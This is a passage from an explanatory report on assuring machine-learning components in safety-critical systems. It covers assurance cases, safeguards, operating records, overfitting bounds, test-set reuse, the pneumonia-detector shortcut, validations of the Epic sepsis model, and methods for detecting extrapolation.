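The method requires a verification set in addition to the developers' own test set. People other than the developers collect it, look for realistic cases that might break the model, and hide these cases from the developers. If the developers saw a failure on a photo of a cyclist in fog, they could add that photo to the training data and remove the failure without making the model any better in fog.

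The method is usable in practice. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies it to the learned component of a pedestrian emergency braking system, and notes that the full process produces 34 items of safety evidence. But a team can follow every step and still have a model that is not good enough, because the method does not set the acceptable level of risk. Hawkins and colleagues suggest basing that level on existing standards, expert opinion or comparison with an existing system.

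They describe such a comparison for a model that refers patients with retinal disease. The model classed 13 urgent cases as routine, and one of the eight specialists who judged the same cases made the same mistake 20 times. The model did better than that specialist, but the comparison does not establish how many missed urgent cases a hospital should accept. The method also lets a team justify a gap in its data instead of filling it, so an assessor may be judging how persuasive the explanation is.

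Delseny and colleagues support the statistical approach but acknowledge its gaps. They want new software standards that cover random errors as well as human mistakes. Their open questions include how to translate performance on a data set into performance in operation, and when a team may stop testing.

An assurance case also applies only to the version of the model that the assessor examined. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) deals mainly with generative AI, where the company using a model often does not control it. If a supplier updates a language model without notice, the evidence may describe a version that is no longer in use. A safety engineer can avoid this by insisting on a fixed copy, but that copy will keep its known faults until the next assessment.

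### Admitting them behind a safeguard

Some designers avoid relying on any argument about the model. They let it propose actions and have a conventional part of the system block any that could cause harm. In a chemical plant, a learned model might adjust the feed to a reactor to increase output, while the hand-written controller still closes the inlet valve at 80 bar. Only the controller needs an integrity level. If the model has overfitted or is extrapolating, the plant loses some product, but the controller keeps the vessel from bursting.

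Like Delseny and colleagues, Salay and colleagues want safeguards where a model's errors are too common for the system to accept. They doubt that more or better training data alone can ever make errors rare enough at high ASILs, because the number of possible situations grows too fast with the number of things that can vary. They suggest limiting the model to a "safety envelope", a set of behaviours known to be safe.

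They also suggest running two pedestrian recognisers with different models and training sets, and treating any disagreement as a sign of failure. Safety would still depend on learned models, and both might miss the same person, so the pair is not a conventional safeguard. Delseny and colleagues list it as an open problem to show that two learned systems are different enough.

The policy is easiest to apply where an ordinary instrument, such as a pressure gauge, can measure the danger. It is harder to apply to recognising pedestrians, where a learned model is needed because conventional software cannot do the job reliably. A simple program can reject some false detections, such as a "pedestrian" who is nine feet tall or jumps across the road between two images. When the model detects no one, the program has no detection to check. Burton notes that missed objects can be harder to catch afterwards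 than false detections, and often matter more for safety. A second sensor such as radar may help, because it can detect that something is ahead without identifying it.

Experts disagree about whether a person can serve as the safeguard. Braband and Schäbe think that an assistance system normally needs no integrity level if a human can always override it. Salay and colleagues warn that drivers who overestimate the automation stop monitoring it and may lose the skill to step in. An override gives little protection if the driver isn't paying attention. This can happen without any malfunction, so a hazard analysis that looks only for faults would miss it.

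### Admitting them on their record

Learned models could be assessed like medicines, which regulators approve mainly on the results of clinical trials. A company can win approval without fully explaining how its drug works, and doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. An assessor taking this approach would ask how many patients a sepsis alarm had helped and harmed, and would not need to know what its weights mean.

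A record is attractive because it covers every cause of failure at once. If overfitting, a shortcut or an ordinary programming error makes the alarm miss patients, the count includes those patients even if nobody can explain the misses. This requires the hospital to follow up every patient, not only those who set off the alarm.

Functional safety has a similar route, called "proven in use", in which engineers rely on a component's operating history. Braband and Schäbe consider it for learned models and put the minimum at 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4. In their experience such figures are hard to reach, so they conclude that assessors must analyse the model itself. Running for 300 million hours would take one device about 34,000 years, or ten thousand devices under three and a half years, but only if they all ran the same model in similar conditions.

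A million cars driven for an hour a day would build the record in 300 days, so it looks more attainable for cars than for chemical plants. But the cars would be on public roads before the evidence existed. Unlike patients in a drug trial, who have agreed to take part and are watched by doctors, pedestrians would not have consented. A manufacturer could run the model without connecting it to the brakes and count what it would have done, but this would not show how drivers behave once they rely on it.

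The comparison with medicines works better for a sepsis alarm than for an aircraft function. Sepsis is common enough in hospitals that researchers can count outcomes in a study of reasonable size, whereas an aircraft function may have to go a billion hours without a catastrophic failure.

Even a good record has to be judged against a baseline. Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out that developers often argue that an AI system is no worse than the people or software it replaces, although nobody formally certified those either. This standard may be sensible for a hospital that already relies on tired staff to notice sepsis, but an aviation authority has a much safer baseline to protect.

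### Two engineering cultures

In its 2025 report, the National Academies committee attributes much of the difficulty to a difference between two professions. Machine-learning researchers mostly try to improve a single component's score on a shared data set that someone else collected. Safety engineers start with the whole system, ask how it could hurt someone, and only then decide what each component must do and what data it needs. The committee concludes that the two groups must reconcile their methods, standards and cultures before learned models can fulfil their promise in safety-critical systems.

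To show the size of the gap, the committee compares an accuracy of 97.0% on ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs, with the error rate of one in a billion often expected of safety-critical systems. The error rates differ by a factor of 30 million. The comparison is rough because the ImageNet figure, from a 2019 paper, is per photograph, whereas the aviation target of one in a billion is per flight hour. A camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 36,000 an hour, which makes the gap look wider, but a system need not fail every time the model gets one picture wrong. The committee's conclusion that existing machine-learning methods cannot close the gap alone does not depend on the exact factor.

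It calls for redesigned components that keep a verified level of accuracy throughout their operating domain. They should output an uncertainty estimate for each input, detect inputs they cannot handle reliably, and stay accurate under a known range of disturbances. Engineers should be able to trace each error to particular training data or to use outside the operating domain.

The committee also wants a new engineering discipline, with its own graduate courses, that draws on both professions. Under its research agenda, public data sets for safety-critical uses would divide a task into scenarios and state how much harm could result in each. Developers would then train the model to reduce risk, the product of harm and probability, and keep it low even if some scenarios became more common. An ordinary benchmark, by contrast, can penalize a model equally for failing to see a child and for mistaking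 a bin for a post.

These proposals combine three of the policies. The demands for specified data and calibrated uncertainty belong to the statistical approach, and the committee also recommends safeguards such as radar and laser sensors that work when the camera fails. It uses the record by asking for an independent body to investigate incidents and near misses, and for compulsory upgrades to remove the known causes. These last two measures conflict, because each upgrade may make the system safer but also replaces the version on which the manufacturer had collected experience.

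The committee rejects excluding learned models from safety functions, but it accepts much of the case for doing so because it finds that current components fall short of safety-critical standards. It is less clear about what redesign can achieve. It wants verified accuracy across the whole operating domain, yet it also says that learned components will never be perfect and that system designers must allow for this. If so, better components would depend less on safeguards but would still need them.

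### Where the views part

Suppose a detector finds 99.9% of pedestrians in images that its developers never saw. Someone who favours statistical evidence would count this towards an assurance case. A supporter of exclusion would reply that the images came from the same streets as the training data, so any shortcut the detector had learned would work on both. They disagree about what a test score shows, which depends partly on how well good scores hold up in another city or hospital.

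They would disagree less if engineers could detect when a model is extrapolating. If a reliable monitor of the kind the Swedish workshop participants favoured flagged unfamiliar inputs, the measured error rate would have to hold only for familiar ones. The National Academies committee warns that such monitors rely on assumptions nobody can check before deployment, in particular that the training data vary in all the ways new inputs will.

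The views also differ on what testing and proof can establish. Supporters of statistical evidence need enough tests to show that dangerous errors are extremely rare. Mathematical proof might satisfy people who reject anything they cannot analyse, but only if it covers a property that matters on the road. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a proof that a network's answer for one image stays the same if no pixel value changes by more than 0.06, which reveals little about how the network performs in rain.

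All of this would matter less if safeguards were sufficient, because an operator could then tolerate an unverified model. Its errors would cause financial loss or inconvenience but not deaths. Whether safeguards are sufficient depends on how many functions resemble the pressure vessel, where a gauge can detect the danger, rather than the road that looks empty but may have a pedestrian on it.

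## Whether a good test score rules out overfitting

A good score on an untouched test set rules out overfitting in the strict sense, within a calculable margin of error. For example, a detector that finds 99.9% of pedestrians in images its developers never saw has passed the standard check. But the score does not guarantee similar performance in another city or hospital. The medical failures described below appeared when researchers tested models on new patients.

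### Parameters and data

Statistics courses traditionally explain overfitting by comparing the number of parameters with the amount of data. In the gas example, two days are enough to determine a straight line, so the other ten can show that a line is the wrong shape. A polynomial with twelve coefficients takes all twelve days to determine, and it passes through every point whether or not gas use depends on temperature, so its perfect fit is no evidence of a real pattern. With twenty coefficients, infinitely many curves pass through all twelve points, and the data provide no basis for choosing among them.

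The usual advice for avoiding overfitting is to use fewer parameters than data points, or to add regularisation, which is any technique that discourages complicated fits, such as a penalty on large weights. By this standard, a network with over a million weights and 50,000 training images would be expected to overfit badly, so an engineer who learned statistics this way has good reason to distrust it.

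### What 10,000 test cases guarantee

With a held-out test set, nobody needs to count parameters. Let p be the share of all relevant cases that a finished model gets wrong, and let p̂ be the share it gets wrong on n test cases. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the chance that the two differ by ε or more:

P( |p̂ − p| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

For 95% confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for ε:

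ε = √( ln(2/0.05) / 2n )

With n = 10,000, this is √(3.69/20,000), or about 0.014, so the measured error is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true error with 95% confidence. Four times as many cases would halve the margin.

The inequality is cautious because it ignores that low error rates vary less from sample to sample. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, use an exact method whose margin for 10,000 cases is at most one percentage point. If a detector missed ten pedestrians out of 10,000, that method would put its true miss rate between about 0.05% and 0.18%. That range is still far too wide for functions that are allowed to fail only once in many millions of hours.

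The number of parameters appears nowhere in the formula. It applies equally to a straight line and to a network with a billion weights, and an assessor can use it without looking inside the model. But it depends on several assumptions:

- The test cases come from the same distribution as the cases the model will meet in use.
- The cases are independent. Ten thousand video frames from ten drives are not, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If each drive in effect counts as one case, n is 10 and the margin is 43 points.
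- Nobody used the test set to build, tune or choose the model.

The guarantee also covers only the average. If 1,000 of the 10,000 images show night scenes, the margin for night driving alone is 4.3 points.

### Networks that could memorise but generalise anyway

The classical account predicts that a network able to fit anything will generalise badly. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They trained several networks on the real labels, then trained the same networks again with every label replaced by a random one. A picture of a frog might be labelled "truck", so there was no relationship between image and label to learn.

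The table gives their results for three networks without the usual regularisation. All three reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels.

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (an image-recognition design) | 1.65 million | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet (an older one) | 1.39 million | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
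| Plain network with three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |

The networks memorised the random labels almost perfectly and then did no better than guessing on new images. With true labels, the same networks had the same capacity to memorise, but what they learned carried over to new images. Regularisation explains only a little of this generalisation. When Zhang and colleagues added random cropping of the images and a penalty on large weights to the Inception network's training, its test accuracy rose from 85.8% to 89.1%.

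When only some of the labels were randomised, the networks still fitted every training example, and their accuracy on new images declined gradually as the share of false labels grew. They had memorised the false labels and still learned the pattern in the true ones, which classical theory would not predict.

### Why parameter counts do not help an assessor

These experiments undermine the classical method of predicting test error from training error. Hoeffding's inequality does not apply directly to training error, because training picks the model precisely for doing well on those examples. The traditional repair is to allow for every model that training could have picked. If there are k of them, the margin becomes

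ε = √( ln(2k/0.05) / 2n )

If each of the Inception network's 1,649,402 weights takes 32 bits, the network has 2 to the power of about 53 million possible settings. With 50,000 training images, ε is then about 19, or 1,900 percentage points. Since no error rate can exceed 100%, the bound does not rule out any outcome.

Statisticians have subtler measures than counting, such as Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of models can fit random labels, on a scale where 1 means perfectly. Zhang and colleagues put it at about 1 because their networks fitted random labels, and this again gives a useless bound. No bound that depends only on the type of network and the number of examples could do better, because it would also have to hold for random labels, on which the same network had a training error of zero and a test error of 90%.

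Newer bounds avoid this problem by taking the trained network into account. If the network can be described in b bits, for example by rounding its weights heavily without losing accuracy, k falls to roughly 2 to the power of b. In the simple formula above, a network trained on 50,000 images would have to fit into about 1,400 bits, the length of a two-line email, to bring the margin down to 10 points. More refined versions, known as PAC-Bayes bounds, are less demanding. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) notes that such bounds can follow the rise and fall of error as networks grow. These bounds therefore help explain why networks generalise, but an assessor with 10,000 fresh test cases already has a simpler guarantee.

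Theorists have not settled the question. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still starts from the observation that these networks generalise well without being restricted to a simple class of models.

### Error that falls again as models grow

Researchers have also found that making a network larger can reduce overfitting. When they train networks of increasing size on the same data, test error first falls, then rises as the networks approach the interpolation threshold (the size at which they can just fit every training example), and then falls again. They call this pattern double descent.

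The polynomial with twelve coefficients is exactly at the threshold for twelve days of data. Only one such curve passes through all the points, and it has to swing wildly to reach the Sunday when the guests stayed. With 1,000 coefficients, infinitely many curves fit, some of them smooth, and a training method that favours small coefficients can find a smooth one. Zhang and colleagues show that for linear models the usual training method does favour small weights, even when it isn't explicitly set up to. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) supports this explanation with a measure of how many parameters a network effectively uses. Beyond the threshold, that number keeps rising for training images but falls for test images.

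The threshold depends on the training procedure as well as the model's size. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) states the hypothesis in terms of effective model complexity, which is roughly the largest number of examples that a given training procedure can fit almost perfectly. Extra complexity should reduce test error when this number is well below or well above the number of training examples, but may reduce or increase it when the two are close.

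Double descent occurs in linear models as well as deep networks, and was known some three decades before its rediscovery in 2019, according to *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that the intermediate rise in test error is no longer expected when developers stop training early, so they may never see it. Having more parameters than training examples is therefore not in itself a reason for an assessor to reject a model, nor is having fewer a reason to accept one.

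### Test sets that developers use again and again

A good test score can rule out overfitting only if nobody has used the test set for tuning, and machine-learning researchers routinely use it that way. Thousands of them have compared models on the same public test images for years and kept the designs that scored best. If this has inflated the scores, published accuracies are poor evidence of how well the models perform on new images.

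Recht and colleagues checked by building new test sets for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. They used the original researchers' image sources and labelling instructions. Every model did worse on the new images, with accuracy falling by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%.

To find the cause, they split the difference between the old and new error rates into three parts:

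L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

L stands for the error rate, S and S′ for the old and new test sets, and D and D′ for the sources they were drawn from. The first bracket is the effect of tuning models to the old test set, the second is the effect of any difference between the sources, and the third is chance. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, chance could account for about one percentage point of the difference in error rate.

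Recent models lost less accuracy on the new images than older models did. If tuning to the old images had caused the losses, recent models should have lost the most, because their designers had the most opportunity to adapt to those images. Each extra point of accuracy on the old ImageNet test came with about 1.1 extra points on the new one, and on CIFAR-10 with about 1.7. The ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that their new images were slightly harder, and they reproduced the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by choosing the easiest of their candidate images.

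A later analysis, *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020), supports them. In the ImageNet project, workers judged whether each candidate image showed the object in question, and the share who said yes is a rough measure of how easy the image is. With only a few workers per image the measure is noisy, so an image can look easier than it is. The 2020 paper measured these shares again and corrected for the noise. Only about 3.6 points of the original 11.7-point drop, give or take 1.5, remained unexplained.

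Contests on the website Kaggle provide a broader check. Contestants submit predictions repeatedly and see their score on one test set, while a second, used only once, decides the winner. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) compared results on the two test sets in over a hundred contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

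The formula for k models may explain why reusing a test set does so little damage. With 10,000 test cases, the margin grows from 1.4 points for a single model to 2.0 for the best of 100 models, and to only 3.0 for the best of a million. These margins hold if the team listed its models before seeing any scores. Contestants who design each model in response to the last score can overfit more, but apparently they rarely do.

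An assessor should still be stricter than Kaggle, because contestants saw only their scores, while a product team can often look at the individual images its model got wrong. Hawkins and colleagues recommend hiding those images from the team.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Conditions barely changed in the ImageNet replication, yet accuracy fell by more than ten points. Larger changes can expose shortcuts that a model has learned. If the coldest days in a set of gas records were all Sundays, a model that relies on the day of the week may score as well as one that relies on temperature, and adding test days with the same pattern would never distinguish them. The model that relies on the day of the week will be badly wrong on a cold Tuesday.

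Several models can do equally well on the same test, and the training data and test score together do not determine which one a team will get. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Even the random starting values of the weights can determine which model results. A team may therefore retrain a model, get the same test score and unknowingly install one that relies on different features.

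### The pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals

The clearest medical example comes from Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York and a network in Indiana. Where patients could be identified, they kept all of a patient's X-rays in the same group, so that the model wasn't tested on near-copies of its training images. They also stopped training when performance on a separate set of images stopped improving, which is the standard precaution against overfitting.

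They measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1.

A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Much of the higher score came from telling the two hospitals apart. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labeled as pneumonia, against 1.2% at NIH, so ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. Within a single hospital, where the source of the X-ray was no longer a clue, the network's AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

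Zech and colleagues trained a second network to identify the hospital each X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of those from NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right, but most other parts of the image also revealed the hospital.

To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, the researchers assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. With 5% pneumonia at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the stronger shortcut raised the AUC to 0.899 on patients from the two hospitals but lowered it to 0.641 in Indiana.

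Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are imprecise. The hospitals also labelled their X-rays by different methods, and the model performed significantly worse outside the training hospitals in only three of five comparisons. Even so, the experiment with the five groups is strong evidence about the cause, because the researchers changed the pneumonia rates themselves.

Using a model in only one hospital would not necessarily prevent the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken in the emergency department from those taken on the wards every time, because the machines came from different manufacturers. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so a model could use the type of machine as another shortcut for predicting it.

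### The sepsis alarm

The pneumonia detector was a research exercise, but the Epic Sepsis Model was already running in hundreds of American hospitals when Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

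Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. At the alert level they studied, the model missed 67% of these cases (1,709), although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. About one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. The model flagged only 183 septic patients who had not received antibiotics in time, the group an alarm is supposed to help.

Overfitting is an unlikely explanation, because this version of the model was a penalised logistic regression, which adds up weighted patient data and penalises large weights. One of the researchers, Karandeep Singh, gave a different explanation in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and timed its onset by when a clinician acted, such as by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of public health agencies and ignored scores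 produced after clinicians had already intervened. Singh did not accuse Epic of miscalculating, but its model had learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, while hospitals wanted to know about the cases clinicians would otherwise miss.

Epic would have gotten the same reassuring result from a larger or cleaner test set with the same labels. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error measured against the test set's labels, so it cannot be used to detect whether those labels stand for the wrong thing.

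### Newer validations

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 outside tests of Epic's prediction tools. The first version of the sepsis model had a pooled AUC of 0.65, and in one study of nine hospitals its AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. Tools for predicting readmission and the need for end-of-life care also fell short of Epic's figures, though the readmission tool did so only slightly. But a tool that predicts whether patients will deteriorate reached 0.79, against Epic's 0.80, so a gap between Epic's figures and outside results is not inevitable.

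Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022. It uses a different method, a large collection of decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUCs ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic reported. The old version's AUCs on the same patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

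The gap has closed on this measure, partly because the new model's test of generalisation was easier. All four health systems had retrained the model on their own records, so nobody knows how well it would do in a hospital that had not. The researchers also used the same clinical definition of sepsis that Epic uses to train the model. Clinicians saw the model's alerts, which may have prompted them to order the blood cultures and antibiotics that count towards that definition.

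Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this last problem. They ran a locally trained copy at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts without showing its scores to clinicians. Over 198,494 visits, the AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three established definitions of sepsis they applied. They trained the model on records from early 2023 and tested it from March to August 2024, and its performance did not drift during the test months.

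A high AUC can also reflect a large number of easy cases. In that study, 68% of the visits were emergency department visits that ended without admission, and hardly any of those patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUC under the definition used in training was 0.75 instead of 0.89.

Hospitals also have to choose the score at which the alarm goes off. In the study by Wong, Currey and colleagues, the alarm had to go off at a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory in Atlanta to catch 60% of septic patients, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many patients or overwhelm its nurses with alerts. Even at the right setting, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would begin within 12 hours. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August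 2025.

All of this concerns one company's tools for hospital records, so it is not evidence that models for reading X-rays now work better at new hospitals than the pneumonia detector did.

### Separating the two worries

Experts who say that a model may have "overfitted" often have different failures in mind. Comparing pairs of scores can separate them.

| Scores to compare | What a large gap points to | Evidence |
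|---|---|---|
| Training data and an untouched test set from the same source | Overfitting in the strict sense | 100% against 10% for networks trained on random labels |
| A reused test set and fresh cases from the same source | Overfitting to the test set | Little sign of it in the Kaggle contests |
| Fresh cases from the same source and cases from the place of use | Distribution shift, often through a shortcut | AUC of 0.931 against 0.815 for the pneumonia detector |

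The first version of the sepsis model does not fit neatly into the table because both the patients and the meaning of the labels changed.

Engineers can rule out overfitting in the strict sense more easily than their other concerns about learned models. They need a sealed test set with enough independent cases, but not a theory of why networks generalise. An engineer who suspects that a pedestrian detector has only learned the streets in its training data is worried about a different problem, distribution shift.

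Zech and colleagues reject the idea that the pneumonia detector was overfitted to its hospitals, though some people would call it that. The distinction matters in practice. The standard remedy for overfitting is more data of the same kind, but a million more X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai, with the same difference in pneumonia rates, would have left the shortcut as useful as before.

To determine whether a particular product is overfitted despite a good test score, an assessor would need to test it on cases from places that supplied no training data, with each kind of case as common as it is there. A pedestrian detector would have to be tested on whole drives in other cities, not extra frames from the same cities. A sepsis alarm would have to run in the hospital that wants to buy it, with its alerts hidden from staff and sepsis defined in a way that matters to the hospital's patients. If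 the hospital retrains the model first, the test has to use patients admitted after the training period.

How precisely a test measures performance in dangerous cases depends on how many of those cases it includes. Estimating the share of septic patients an alarm catches, to within five percentage points, requires about 740 septic patients under Hoeffding's inequality. At a hospital like Michigan's, where 7% of stays involved sepsis, that takes around 10,500 stays. Similarly, a road test has to count how many pedestrians the car encounters at night.

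The assessor should also check how well a model that ignores the relevant evidence would score on the same test. Ranking X-rays by hospital, without using the images, took a few lines of arithmetic and gave an AUC of 0.861, which was a reason to be cautious about the learned model's 0.931. This check works only for shortcuts that somebody has thought of, and tests in new places cover only the conditions that occur there. To catch other problems, engineers would need a way to recognise inputs unlike the data on which they tested the model.

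## Whether engineers can tell when a model is extrapolating

The curve y = 1/(1 + 25x²) is a smooth hump that rises to 1 at x = 0 and falls to about 0.04 at x = −1 and x = 1. A polynomial of degree 10 fitted to eleven equally spaced points on the curve from −1 to 1 passes exactly through all eleven.

| x | Position | True height | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Midway between two measured points near the centre | 0.80 | 0.84 |
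| 0.95 | Between the last two measured points | 0.04 | 1.92 |
| 1.1 | Just outside the data | 0.03 | −26.7 |

The polynomial's result has the wrong sign at 1.1, where it is extrapolating, but it is also 45 times too high at 0.95, where it is interpolating. An alarm that sounded only outside the range of the data would have missed the error at 0.95. Checking the distance to the nearest measurement would not have helped either, because the error at 0.95 is more than 40 times as large as the error at 0.1, even though 0.95 is 0.05 from a measured point and 0.1 is twice as far from one.

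Nobody would use this polynomial in a car, and most learned models behave better between data points. Even so, safety depends on whether the model is wrong about a new input, while most alarms measure whether the input is unlike the training data.

### Where the training data end

The simplest check for extrapolation sounds an alarm when any input leaves its normal range. Suppose a plant has 100 instruments whose readings vary independently, and an engineer calls a reading normal if it falls in the central 95% of its past values. The chance that all 100 are normal at once is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, so the alarm would sound 99.4% of the time even if nothing had changed. To cut that to 5%, each range would have to cover 99.95% of past readings. Real readings are not independent, which makes false alarms rarer but also means the check can miss a new combination of readings that are each within range.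 For example, a vessel can be hot while its pressure is low, a combination nobody has seen, without setting off the alarm.

The convex hull takes combinations into account. With two variables, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the data points. In general, a new input x lies inside the hull if it is a weighted average of the training inputs:

x = Σ αᵢxᵢ, with every αᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ αᵢ = 1

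Many researchers call a prediction interpolation if the input lies inside the convex hull of the training data, and extrapolation if it lies outside. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) use this definition in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* to conclude that learned models almost always extrapolate. They cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. When d is large, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull of N earlier ones unless N exceeds roughly 2^(d/2)/d. For 100 dimensions, this threshold is about 11 trillion examples, and it nearly doubles with every two dimensions added.

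Real images also fall outside the convex hull of the training data more often as the number of dimensions grows. Balestriero and colleagues used a trained network to summarise each photograph in 512 numbers, then picked some of those numbers at random. With 10 numbers, 90% of the ImageNet test images fell inside the hull of a million training images. The share dropped to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30. Since networks classify such images well, the researchers argue that hull membership is a poor guide to whether a model will be right.

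Yousefzadeh and Cao (2022), in *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?*, draw a more cautious conclusion from the same definition. In records of HIV patients with 23 variables, about 15% of test patients fell outside the hull of 838,860 training records. In two smaller data sets, the share was 52% for income and 54% for credit risk. One HIV patient outside the hull had an estimated kidney filtration rate of 5, where anything below 60 indicates kidney disease. The nearest point in the hull, a weighted average of training patients, had a rate of 88. Yousefzadeh and Cao want software to report every extrapolation to the doctor, with its size and the variables involved, and to refer extreme cases to human experts. A doctor would learn from the report that her patient is unusual, but not how wrong the model is likely to be, because the check uses only the data.

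The hull also includes gaps in the data. If a plant has run at 40% and 90% load but never in between, 65% still lies inside the hull. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026) argues that predictions in large gaps on a map are about as hard as predictions for new areas. When there are more variables than training examples, a new point almost never falls inside the hull, and *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) calls the check useless in that case. *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* (2022) instead defines extrapolation as leaving the support of the training distribution, roughly the region where training data could have occurred. This definition accounts for gaps, but engineers must estimate the region from a sample.

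Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied to Balestriero and colleagues that counting dimensions is misleading. He studied small networks that classify handwritten digits or the CIFAR-10 photographs. He could compress the activity of the 128 units in their last layer before the answer into four to eight numbers with almost no loss of accuracy. In this compressed space, nearly all test images lay inside the hull.

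Compressing the data may exaggerate this result. No corner of a many-dimensional cube lies inside the hull of the other corners. Balestriero and colleagues found that popular methods for drawing such data in two dimensions hid this fact. *Over-parameterization* (2022) also reports test images outside the hull in a learned space of 64 dimensions.

More importantly for an engineer, Bonnasse-Gahot also found that networks were more often right about test images close to a training image, whether he measured distance on the 128 units or in the compressed space. Distance predicted errors better than hull membership did, though the pattern did not hold for one poorly performing type of network under some measures of distance.

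Distance in learned features still depends on what the network has learned to distinguish. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) describes a network trained only on the digits 0 to 4. It separated those digits into clear clusters, but 5 to 9 stayed mixed together. Training gives a network no pressure to separate things it never has to distinguish, so a new kind of object can land close to a familiar one.

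### How common models behave far from their data

Flexible models perform well where data are dense but often get worse quickly outside those regions, according to *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026). How they fail depends on the type of model.

Many neural networks use units that replace negative sums with zero. Such a network computes a surface made of flat pieces, and the outermost pieces continue for ever. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that the predictions of two-layer networks of this kind quickly become linear in any direction away from the origin. If a network learned y = x² up to x = 4 and then continued in a straight line at the correct slope of 8, it would predict 64 at x = 10 instead of 100. *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022) notes that networks built from units that level off, such as tanh, tend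 towards a constant instead.

The straight pieces also make classifiers overconfident. A classifier computes a score for each category, and with two categories it turns the difference between the scores into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−difference)). If the difference grows from zero by 0.5 with each step away from the data, p reaches 99.3% after ten steps and 99.995% after twenty. A network can therefore assign a probability of almost 100% to a category for an image that resembles nothing in its training data. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra et al., 2026) cites an earlier proof that this probability can come arbitrarily close to 100%.

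Ordinary decision trees, and ensembles that average many of them, can only return values within the range of their training answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) tests trees on the sum 2x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃, with training inputs between 0 and 1 and therefore true answers between 0 and 6. When all three inputs are 2, the basic tree cannot reach the right answer, 12. For the household's gas use at −15 °C, where the straight line overshoots, a tree would roughly repeat the figure for the coldest recorded days, which is probably too low.

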